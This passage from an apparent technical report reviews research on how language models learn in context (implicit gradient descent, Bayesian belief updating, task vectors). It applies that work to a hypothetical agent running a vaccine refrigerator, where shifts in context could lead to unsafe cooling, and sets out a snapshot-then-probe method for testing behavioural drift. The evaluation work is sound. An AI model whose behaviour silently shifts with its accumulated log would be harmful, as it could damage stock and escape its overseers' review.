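Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to pretrained language models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example adds to the layer's weights an error signal multiplied by that example's input. The trained layer's output for a new input is therefore its original output plus a sum of the error signals, each weighted by how well its example's input matches the new one. That sum is linear attention,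 with the error signals as values and the old inputs as keys, so attention to examples in a context acts like a change in weights. The derivation leaves out softmax, but *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) derives a similar result with softmax included, for a reference model in a higher-dimensional space.

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples in a single pass. In-context learning also corrected 85.56% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89.39% in the larger. Part of this overlap is unsurprising, because in-context learning answered many questions correctly overall. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the smaller model's overlap was 91.84%, while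 its accuracy on the whole set with in-context learning was 92.7%. Its accuracy with fine-tuning was only 73.9%, so the two procedures gave substantially different results.

### Writing a piece of context as a change in weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that any piece of context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change in its weights. The theorem does not depend on gradient descent or on examples.

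A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from the context, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying the attention layer's output by a weight matrix W. Let a be that output for the current token without some piece of context, and a_C the output with it. The aim is a change ΔW that makes the altered matrix treat a just as W treats a_C, so that (W + ΔW)·a = W·a_C. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, in the sense that the squares of its entries have the lowest sum, is:

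```
ΔW = W·(a_C − a)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²
```

The formula multiplies a column by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest nonzero change. For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let the attention output be (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The difference is (0, 2), and ‖a‖² is 1.

```
ΔW = | 0  0 |      W + ΔW = | 1  0 |
     | 2  0 |               | 2  1 |
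```

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), so the altered network without the context passes on the same vector as the original network with the context. The new matrix also leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because the smallest change has no effect on vectors at right angles to a. A larger change, adding 2 to both entries of the bottom row, would give the same result for (1, 0) but would turn (0, 1) into (0, 3).

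Real transformer blocks also have a path that carries the attention output past the feed-forward network. The full theorem accounts for this path by also changing a bias, a constant that the network adds, and it covers stacks of any number of blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), by Innocenti and Achour, extends the result to any token in the sequence and to more realistic versions of the path.

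Dherin and colleagues checked their formulas on a 10-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression. The block outputs when the network read the context matched those when it ran without the context on altered weights, to about 10⁻⁶. The researchers then gave a trained transformer a growing number of examples and calculated the equivalent weight change at each length. They also fine-tuned the same feed-forward weights on the same examples. In-context learning and fine-tuning reduced the error on new questions in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in closely similar directions.

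In another test, they replaced the attention layer with a recurrent layer of similar size. With attention, each new example changed the equivalent weights by less than the one before, and the changes shrank towards zero. With the recurrent layer, the changes stayed unstable. Every example in one of these contexts came from the same underlying function, but in the vaccine store someone can change the conditions at any time by shutting the door. The attention result therefore doesn't show that the hundredth line of the store's log matters less than the tenth.

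### What the theorem leaves open

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. The computer processes the context in the normal way, and its output equals what a calculation with the changed weights would produce.

The equivalent change also differs for each query token, the token from which the network makes its next prediction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second query has an attention output of (0, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. The change that worked for the first query leaves (0, 1) as it is, so the second query needs a different change, with a 3 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the queries came from readings of 6.4 °C and 3 °C in the vaccine store, the same three-line log would correspond to one set of altered weights at the first reading and another at the second. The theorem therefore accounts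 for the agent's action at one reading, but it does not supply a single set of weights that represents the whole control law κₜ.

Dherin and colleagues describe the sequence of weight changes, one for each added token, as a form of gradient descent. They also point out that any sequence of additions can be written this way by algebra alone. Suppose someone turns a dial at random from 40 to 55 and then to 30. If w is the dial's setting, the first turn is a step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss −15w, and the second is a step on the loss 25w. Both losses are worked out from the moves after they happen. The researchers say the substance of their result is in how the steps measure each token's effect on the attention output. They recover ordinary least-squares training only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

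The theorem holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained transformer that cannot learn anything from its context, so it cannot be evidence that a network learns. It resembles the rule κₜ(y) = π(cₜ, y), which moves everything the agent remembers from the inputs into the control law. Dherin and colleagues have shown that, for a transformer, the remembered part can go into the weights.

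They also tried to find one weight change that would work for every query, by calculating the exact changes for a set of calibration queries and choosing the matrix that best fit them all by least squares. In the two-dimensional example, a matrix with 3 in the top right, 2 in the bottom left and zeros elsewhere handles both queries exactly. It would also add (3, 2) to an attention output of (1, 1), which is an error if the context leaves that output unchanged. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they varied the number of calibration queries from 1 to 100. As the number grew, accuracy on new queries improved and the gap between new and calibration queries narrowed. Such a matrix would be an approximate κₜ in the form of weights, although nobody has shown how well it would work for an agent with a long and varied log.

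Current language models lack some of the parts that the original proof relied on, such as bias terms. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. They asked Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then generated the forecast again without the prompt, using altered weights recalculated for every token. With 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched. With a 16-bit format often used to save memory, 87.5% matched, and a more stable form of the calculation raised this to 100%.

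Goldwaser and colleagues' method first runs the original model with the full context and records its activations, because the altered weights have to reproduce them. The method therefore cannot predict what an agent will do with a log it has not yet read. The researchers note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output and that they chose theirs for simplicity. They also state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it runs.

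### The dispute over pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the existing evidence did not establish whether language models perform gradient descent on their examples. The constructions prove that some transformer weights implement gradient descent, but not that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Most of the supporting experiments trained networks directly on sequences of regression examples, while language models learn to predict the next word of natural text.

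Shen and colleagues compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, an open language model. At that model's dimensions, von Oswald's construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but the model's own matrices are much less sparse. The construction also multiplies by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, so it needs the number of examples in advance. Shen and colleagues saw no explanation of how a trained transformer would get that number.

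In the vaccine store, this dependence could be dangerous. The step size of 0.1 suited two trials. If the log held 200 copies of each trial, the same frozen layer would add up 200 times as much and estimate a gain of 200. To cool the store by 2 °C, an agent would then apply a hundredth of a unit. Softmax guards against this failure because its scores add up to one.

Shen and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it updates the weights, so their order makes no difference. When LLaMA-7B was given the same eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied far more with in-context learning than with gradient descent.

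Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that this objection disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. The result then depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the second trial had failed, so that the examples were (1, 2) and (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, taking them one at a time gives w = 0.12 in that order and w = 0.20 in reverse. But Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two variants that can depend on order, and in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either.

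Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. On four classification datasets, they gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. They measured accuracy and the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens. Two in-context runs with the examples in different orders resembled each other more than either resembled the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised them to between 65% and 75%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

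These comparisons are strong evidence against treating in-context learning as ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a small inner model. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the theory describes a few steps. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned selected parts of single layers, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be, and found the same gap. They acknowledged that they could not search every part of the network.

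Dai and colleagues compared the directions in which in-context learning and fine-tuning shift a model's attention outputs. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.186. Deutch and colleagues reran the analysis on the same model and found that this measure was flawed because Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues showed that, after this rescaling, two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the rescaling, the model's average fell to 0.102.

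They also ran the comparison on an untrained copy of the model, which cannot learn in context. The untrained copy matched or beat the trained model on four of five datasets by this corrected measure. But the trained model did better on three of the five by a corrected measure of attention patterns.

Deutch and colleagues gave a structural reason for the poor match. When a transformer processes its context, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. They designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, but it was still low.

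Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "gradient descent". Dai and colleagues meant training the language model itself, while von Oswald and colleagues meant training a small function inside a network, such as the single weight w. The results of Deutch and colleagues are evidence against in-context learning being gradient descent in the first sense but hardly against the second, as they say themselves. No one has yet found such a function being trained inside a large language model, or shown that there is none.

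Findings from 2025 and 2026 have not closed the gap. *IA2* (2025) compared the activations of several language models after fine-tuning with those produced by in-context examples. The two were not aligned, and the researchers concluded that the models adapt to fine-tuning and to in-context examples by different means. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent and also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar examples. It cites evidence for and against the comparison with gradient descent. In one study, rare examples influenced language models more than common ones, as expected of an error-driven learner, while another found signs of a faster optimisation method than gradient descent. Kaneko and Baldwin's *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) extended the analogy to examples that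 carry scores, but the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### What an analyst can infer about a deployed agent

The networks in the regression experiments changed their predictions systematically as examples arrived, while their weights stayed the same. A hazard analyst therefore could not find out what the agent had learned during a shift by comparing its weight files from before and after. The change depends entirely on the context, so a fresh context removes it unless the harness reloads the same material from memory.

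The gradient descent account is also compatible with a fixed control algorithm. In von Oswald's construction, the frozen weights contain the learning procedure and the step size, and only the estimate of w changes, like the stored estimate in the earlier cooling calculation. Even if language models turn out to work this way, their control algorithm could still be described as fixed.

We should not assume that a deployed agent has the reassuring properties of gradient descent. Small steps, insensitivity to the order of examples and gradual improvement are properties of particular versions of gradient descent, and LLaMA-7B lacked one of them. In von Oswald's construction, the step size acts as an adaptation gain, and an engineer could read it from the matrices, which nobody can do for a commercial language model.

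The uncertainty matters in practice because different procedures lead to different conclusions from the same log. Suppose the agent uses what it has learned from the two trials, (1, 2) and (2, 4), to cool the store from 7 °C to 5 °C.

| Procedure inside the agent | Predicted drop from three units | Temperature the store reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Two steps of gradient descent | 4.5 °C | 4.3 °C |
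| Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 | 5.0 °C | 4.6 °C |
| Least squares | 6.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Copying the most similar trial | 4.0 °C | 5.0 °C |

Least squares and copying give the same result here only because the log contains a trial with a drop of exactly 2 °C, the trials are clean and consistent, and the store still behaves as it did when the agent recorded them. The procedures could differ much more if the door were shut, a probe were faulty, or the log held four hundred lines of mixed evidence.

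Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may recognise a familiar task from the examples and then draw on what it learned in pretraining, so the agent may not be fitting a model to its log. In that case, three lines about weak cooling would call up a rule the model already had, perhaps for a fridge with its door open, rather than train a new one for the vaccine store.

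## In-context learning as belief updating or task selection

An agent could also learn in context without training anything inside itself. It may use its log to update its belief about which of several situations it is in, then act on that belief. This would make it a controller with a fixed policy and a changing belief. Alternatively, the log may activate a task that the model learned during training, as Shen and colleagues suggested. The agent would then be a controller that switches among stored control laws.

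### A fixed rule acting on a changing belief

Suppose the agent considers two possibilities, that the compressor is healthy or that it is weak, and starts with a probability of 0.1 (the prior) that it is weak. The store then reads 6.4 °C in two successive hours, and a reading that high is eight times as likely with a weak compressor as with a healthy one.

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, because each reading multiplies them by eight. The odds here are the probability of a weak compressor divided by the probability of a healthy one.

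```
before the readings    odds 1/9     probability 1/10  = 0.10
after one reading      odds 8/9     probability 8/17  = 0.47
after two readings     odds 64/9    probability 64/73 = 0.88
```

The agent's rule is to set the cooling to 40%, and to double that whenever it believes the probability of a weak compressor is above 0.5. It sets 40% after one reading and 80% after two, because the second reading raises that probability above the threshold. The rule stays the same throughout, though someone who saw only the readings and the cooling efforts could reasonably conclude that the control law changed at the second reading.

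A conventional program would store the probability as a number in cₜ and update it with Φ. A language model agent stores the log instead, so the model would have to recompute the probability in every call. Both Bayes' rule and the threshold would then be part of π.

The same arithmetic can make an agent with a long log slow to react. Suppose the log begins with twenty ordinary readings, each twice as likely from a healthy compressor as from a weak one. The odds of a weak compressor fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 9.4 million. If the compressor then weakens, the probability passes 0.5 only after eight high readings in a row, so the agent takes eight hours to react instead of two. The delay comes from assuming that the compressor's condition never changes. An agent that allowed for a change in any hour would react sooner.

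### Inferring the concept behind a text

Language models could acquire this kind of inference just by learning to predict text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually follows a consistent pattern, which they call its concept. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers the concept from the opening sentences will predict the rest better, and it can use the same skill on examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most probable way to continue "Marie Curie was". In slightly simplified notation, the prediction is:

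```
p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)
```

The sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. As examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on one of them.

Suppose that in the vaccine store, the healthy-compressor concept always leads to 40% cooling and the weak-compressor concept always leads to 80%. The equation then gives 80% cooling a probability of 0.47 after one reading and 0.88 after two. If the software always takes the most probable output, the agent behaves exactly like the fixed rule with a threshold of 0.5. If the software samples according to these probabilities, the agent sets cooling to 80% almost half the time after one reading.

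Xie and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. The training text for each concept must come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The language model must match that text's statistics exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must have appeared in training. Each example must also carry enough signal to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples.

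To test the theory, they generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with their length. In one setting with 64 examples, a 4-layer transformer reached 60.2% and a 16-layer one reached 84.7%. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompt came from a concept absent from the training text.

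A controller that fails on new concepts can become confident in a false explanation. Suppose the agent considers only healthy and weak compressors, but the real cause of the warmth is a door left ajar. High readings are still eight times as likely with a weak compressor as with a healthy one, so the agent's belief that the compressor is weak rises to 0.88.

The trained networks were not perfect belief updaters either. Multiplying odds gives the same answer in any order, but reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Bayes' theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) calls the Bayesian view of in-context learning common, but cites a dissenting study and others in which language models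 departed from correct probabilistic reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains both the strength and the weakness by calling the process "amortized" inference. The model learns a computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and then reuses it with little computation, along with any assumptions in the training data.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. A linear function of the networks' activations recovered an ideal observer's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it would give to each hidden state. Exact updating works through a sequence one step at a time, whereas a transformer processes it in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that such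 networks carry out a version of the update that attention can compute.

### Dual control

Control theorists have long studied controllers that act on beliefs. Feldbaum proposed one in 1960 under the name dual control. As Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the controller combines the physical state and the unknown parameters into one augmented state, and controls that. In Åström's version, which he used for an integrator with an unknown gain, the controller calculates a "hyperstate", a probability distribution over states and parameters, and feeds it to a nonlinear control law.

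The name "dual" refers to the two jobs that each action does, steering the process and revealing how it responds. Cautious control, which allows for uncertainty but makes no trial moves, can fail at both. Suppose the store is 2 °C too warm, and the agent's estimate of the cooling gain is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If effort costs nothing, the cautious action is:

```
u = estimate · x / (estimate² + sd²) = 0.5 · 2 / (0.25 + 4) = 0.24
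```

A certainty-equivalent controller, which ignores the uncertainty, would apply 4 units. If random disturbances move the temperature with a standard deviation of 1 °C an hour, the 4 units would cut the standard deviation of the gain estimate from 2 to 0.25, while the cautious 0.24 units would cut it only to 1.8. Klenske and Hennig describe the extreme case, the "turn-off phenomenon", in which high uncertainty keeps the actions so small that the controller neither acts nor learns. A store could drift past 8 °C this way.

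A full dual controller makes trial moves because it accounts for what it will learn from them. Klenske and Hennig show that this requires planning at least two steps ahead, since information from the last action comes too late to use. They also note that exact solutions are intractable for most systems. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for linear systems with a single input whose effect is unknown. The policy adds a random term to its actions while data are scarce. Once it has enough data, it acts as an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller, so an observer would see two styles of control from one policy.

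Xie and colleagues' account covers only prediction. A model may infer from its log that the compressor is weak without acting to test the inference, so an analyst cannot assume that a language model agent will run such tests. The tests may also be hazardous, since extra cooling to measure the compressor's gain could freeze the stock when the store is already near 2 °C.

### Selecting a task learned in training

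In the selection account, the examples only have to indicate which task to perform. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether a language model compresses its examples into one vector that identifies the task. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". The researchers ran models on examples like these followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and copied the activations of the final arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the models on the real question without the examples and pasted in the copied vector at the same layer.

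Across 18 simple tasks, models given the vector in place of the examples kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%. In another experiment, the examples and the pasted vector came from different tasks. When the examples showed how to return the last item of a list and the vector came from returning the first, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. The model therefore relied mainly on the vector, even though it could still read the examples.

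Hendel and colleagues extracted the vector using a dummy question, so it did not depend on the real one, whereas the equivalent weight change of Dherin and colleagues differs for every query. If a task vector could summarise the vaccine store's log, it would come close to representing the whole control law κₜ, because the same vector would apply to readings of 6.4 °C and 3 °C. However, Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers and left open whether harder tasks need more than one vector.

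Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. They ran a model on examples with shuffled answers, which hide the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correct examples of that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten heads did the most to restore the right answer. Adding up those heads' average outputs gave the task's function vector.

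| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the function vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), examples with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures are averages over six tasks and count only questions that the model could already answer after ten correct examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with 1.5% without the vector. The vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector triggers a procedure in the later layers and does not carry out the task itself.

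Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell substantially, and the effect was stronger in larger models. They also disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the function vector heads stayed active.

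It is still unclear how much a task vector resembles a pointer to a stored task. The main conjecture of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the context, which would make it more like a single condensed example than a label for a rule.

### Switching among stored control laws

The classic way to switch control laws is gain scheduling, which Åström defines as adjusting a controller's parameters according to a direct measurement of conditions. He contrasts this with adaptation, in which the controller continuously adjusts its parameters from its regular signals. With a door sensor, an engineer could give the vaccine store two laws, one adding ten points of cooling per degree when the door is shut and another adding thirty when it is open. The engineer would write both laws before the store went into use,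 and the sensor reading would only determine which one applied.

The store has no door sensor, so the agent would have to infer the door's position from its log. That is closer to supervisory control, in which a supervisor chooses from a set of candidate controllers. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) distinguishes supervisors that estimate which model fits the process from those that rule out controllers that perform inadequately. It also warns that switching can cause instability even when every candidate is stable.

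As an artificial example, suppose the air and the vials are both 1 °C too warm. Under law A, the next air error is twice the current vial error, and the next vial error is zero. Under law B, the next vial error is twice the current air error, and the next air error is zero. Either law, used alone, removes both errors within two hours.

| Hour | Law A throughout (air, vials) | Law B throughout (air, vials) | A and B alternating (air, vials) |
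|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |

With alternating laws, the larger error doubles every hour. An analyst who approved A and B separately would miss this. Switching too slowly is also dangerous. Åström attributes the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane to logic in its adaptive autopilot that did not raise the gain fast enough.

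### When a model retrieves and when it generalises

Belief updating and task selection can be hard to tell apart, because a model that is nearly certain of one stored task behaves as if it had selected it. There is a clearer distinction between models that can only return to tasks from training and models that can work out new ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with two ideal Bayesian predictors in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The memorising predictor assigns probability only to the exact tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor assigns it across the whole range from which those tasks came.

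Suppose the training data covered only stores with cooling gains of 0.5 and 1, and the real gain is 0.2. The memorising predictor's belief settles on 0.5. To cool the store by 2 °C, it applies 4 units, which cool it by only 0.8 °C. The generalising predictor can estimate 0.2 and apply the 10 units needed. But if a misleading log led it to estimate a gain of 0.02, it could apply 100 units, far outside anything in its training.

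Wurgaft and colleagues trained the networks on three kinds of problem: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised early in training and later went back to memorising. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

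```
log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK
```

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's accuracy advantage on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. With more training, the accuracy term grows and eventually outweighs the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three parameters across 11 training runs in each setting, and on regression their model explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Wider networks memorised more. The networks' behaviour changed abruptly near the boundary between the two strategies. These tests covered only sequences like those in training.

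A single network can also use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems. On familiar tasks, the activations were a weighted mixture of task vectors, and the weights closely followed the correct Bayesian probabilities as the context grew. When the experimenters set the weights themselves, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. This connects the two accounts, since task vectors can represent a belief about the task as well as a choice of task.

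Networks trained on enough different tasks handled unfamiliar tasks through activation directions nearly separate from the task-vector directions they used for familiar ones. Suppressing the task-vector directions removed at least 84% of the benefit of context on familiar tasks and at most 13% on unfamiliar ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 85% to almost 100% of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% on familiar ones. The researchers did not run these interventions on pretrained language models, but in most of the 12 they examined, familiar and unfamiliar tasks occupied similarly separate directions.

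Some contexts have no compact summary. When Yan and colleagues hid a sequence of matching brackets among random tokens, the network's activations depended on the whole sequence of brackets so far. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of the variation in those activations unexplained. A hazard analyst therefore cannot assume that a few probabilities can replace a long log, even for a network that handles the log well.

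### Sudden changes in behaviour

Belief updating can produce abrupt changes in much larger models too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that fitted an unusual personality, such as a narcissistic one. They then asked whether it would make a new statement, and measured the probability of an answer in character. Their model of the change is:

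```
log odds of the new behaviour = b + γ · N^(1−α)
```

N is the number of examples, b reflects the prior, and α makes each further example count for less, unlike the readings in the compressor calculation. If each line of a log is one example, then with invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the behaviour is 0.12 after 4 lines, 0.5 after 16 and 0.88 after 36.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, averaged over five personalities. It also predicted how many examples would make the new behaviour the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. These data included runs with activation steering, in which the experimenters added a vector to the model's activations. Steering moved the switching point as a change in the prior would. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and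 only for behaviours with two alternatives, so it cannot predict when a particular agent will switch.

Yan and colleagues saw a similar change inside the same language model. They used task vectors for three personalities to measure how strongly the model's activations matched each one. The share of the total match that went to the personality shown in the context rose from one third with no examples to 0.95 with 128 examples. They had no correct Bayesian probability to compare these shares with, so the result is only suggestive.

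### Three accounts of the same agent

The optimisation account can now be set beside the other two.

| Account | What changes as the log grows | What stays fixed | Can an analyst list the possible behaviours in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The weights of a small inner model | The frozen weights and the learning procedure they contain | No, because the inner weights can take any value |
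| Belief updating | The probability of each situation | The possible situations, the prior and the rule for acting on beliefs | Only if the situations are few and the rule has a few set responses |
| Task selection | Which stored task is active | The stored tasks and the way the context selects them | In principle, if the model cannot blend tasks |

All three are compatible with a fixed π and a changing κₜ. They differ in how much an analyst could learn about κₜ beforehand. With a true gain schedule, the analyst could examine each law, the conditions for switching, and the effects of switching back and forth. A language model comes with no list of laws to examine. Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors together sometimes produced a new combined task, so even a complete list of stored tasks might not cover every behaviour.

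Researchers can sometimes identify the active task from a model's internal activations. When Hendel and colleagues translated task vectors into the words they most resembled, the vector for translating French into English yielded words such as "English", which had not appeared in the prompt. This method could help with a deployed agent whose weights can be inspected, but it would not reveal which other tasks a different log might activate. A model trained on equipment manuals has probably learned how to run a freezer as well as a refrigerator. If a note in the agent's memory calls the vaccine refrigerator "the freezer", the agent could select the rule for running a freezer and destroy the vaccines, even if it follows that rule perfectly.

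## Testing whether an agent's behaviour rule shifts with context

A tester can measure how far an agent's control law κₜ moves as its context fills, even without being able to list the agent's possible behaviours in advance. The tester can save the agent's internal state at several points in a run, give each saved copy the same situations and compare the actions.

### The test procedure

The tester first fixes the model's weights, the harness version and the settings that control how randomly the model samples its outputs, so that only the context varies. A harness update halfway through a test could easily look like an effect of context. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models of similar ability in three harnesses on 100 software tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage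 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The sampling settings should match those in deployment, because a tester who turned off random sampling could miss actions that the agent takes only one time in a hundred.

The tester then writes probes for the vaccine store, each specifying the temperature reading, the true state of the store and what will happen over the next hour. For example, a probe might give a reading of 6.4 °C with the door shut and no deliveries. The agent sets the cooling, a simulator works out the next temperature, and the tester counts the action as unsafe if that temperature is outside the range of 2 to 8 °C. Setting the cooling to 95% on this probe would be unsafe because it would cool the store to 1.2 °C. Some probes should use readings that never occurred in the run, such as 3 °C.

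Next, the tester runs the agent and saves its context and memory after, say, 10, 100 and 400 hours. The tester sends each probe to its own disposable copy of the saved state, so no probe enters the log and affects the next one. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "snapshot-then-probe" in *ContextEcho*.

The probes must be the same at every context length. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It tested an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, an energy company, covering the months leading up to its collapse. The cumulative count of unsafe replies rose both with and without memory as the emails became more sensitive. If the test had included only the agent with memory, the rise could have been mistaken for an effect of memory.

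Finally, the tester changes what the saved copies contain.

| What the tester does | Result | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the probes at longer and longer contexts | Unsafe rate rises | Something that builds up during the run |
| Replaces the log with meaningless filler of the same length | Rate stays high | The length of the context, not its content |
| Clears the context and keeps the memory | Rate stays high | The saved notes, which are enough on their own |
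| Clears the memory, including notes already copied into the context | Rate stays high | The log, which is enough on its own |
| Clears both | Rate stays high | Something outside both, such as a script the agent wrote or an unannounced model update |
| Puts one run's transcript into a fresh copy of the agent | Rate matches the first run | The text of the transcript |
| Puts the same transcript into a different model | Rate stays low | The first model's way of responding to that text |

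### A worked case with 200 probes per condition

Suppose a tester gives the vaccine store agent 200 probes in each of four conditions, with these invented results.

| Condition | Unsafe actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent, before the run | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| After a long run | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| After the run, with the context cleared and the memory kept | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
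| After the run, with both cleared | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which suits small rates, and show the range of true rates that fits each count reasonably well. To compare two conditions, the tester needs an interval for the difference between them. For the memory condition and the full reset, it is:

```
difference      = 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05
standard error  = √(0.06·0.94/200 + 0.01·0.99/200) = 0.018
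interval        = 0.05 ± 1.96 · 0.018 = 0.014 to 0.086
```

The saved notes raised the unsafe rate by an estimated 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points. From the fresh agent to the long run, the rate rose by an estimated 3.8 to 12.2 points. Both increases are probably real. Clearing everything brought the rate back to about 1%, so the cause was in the context and the memory.

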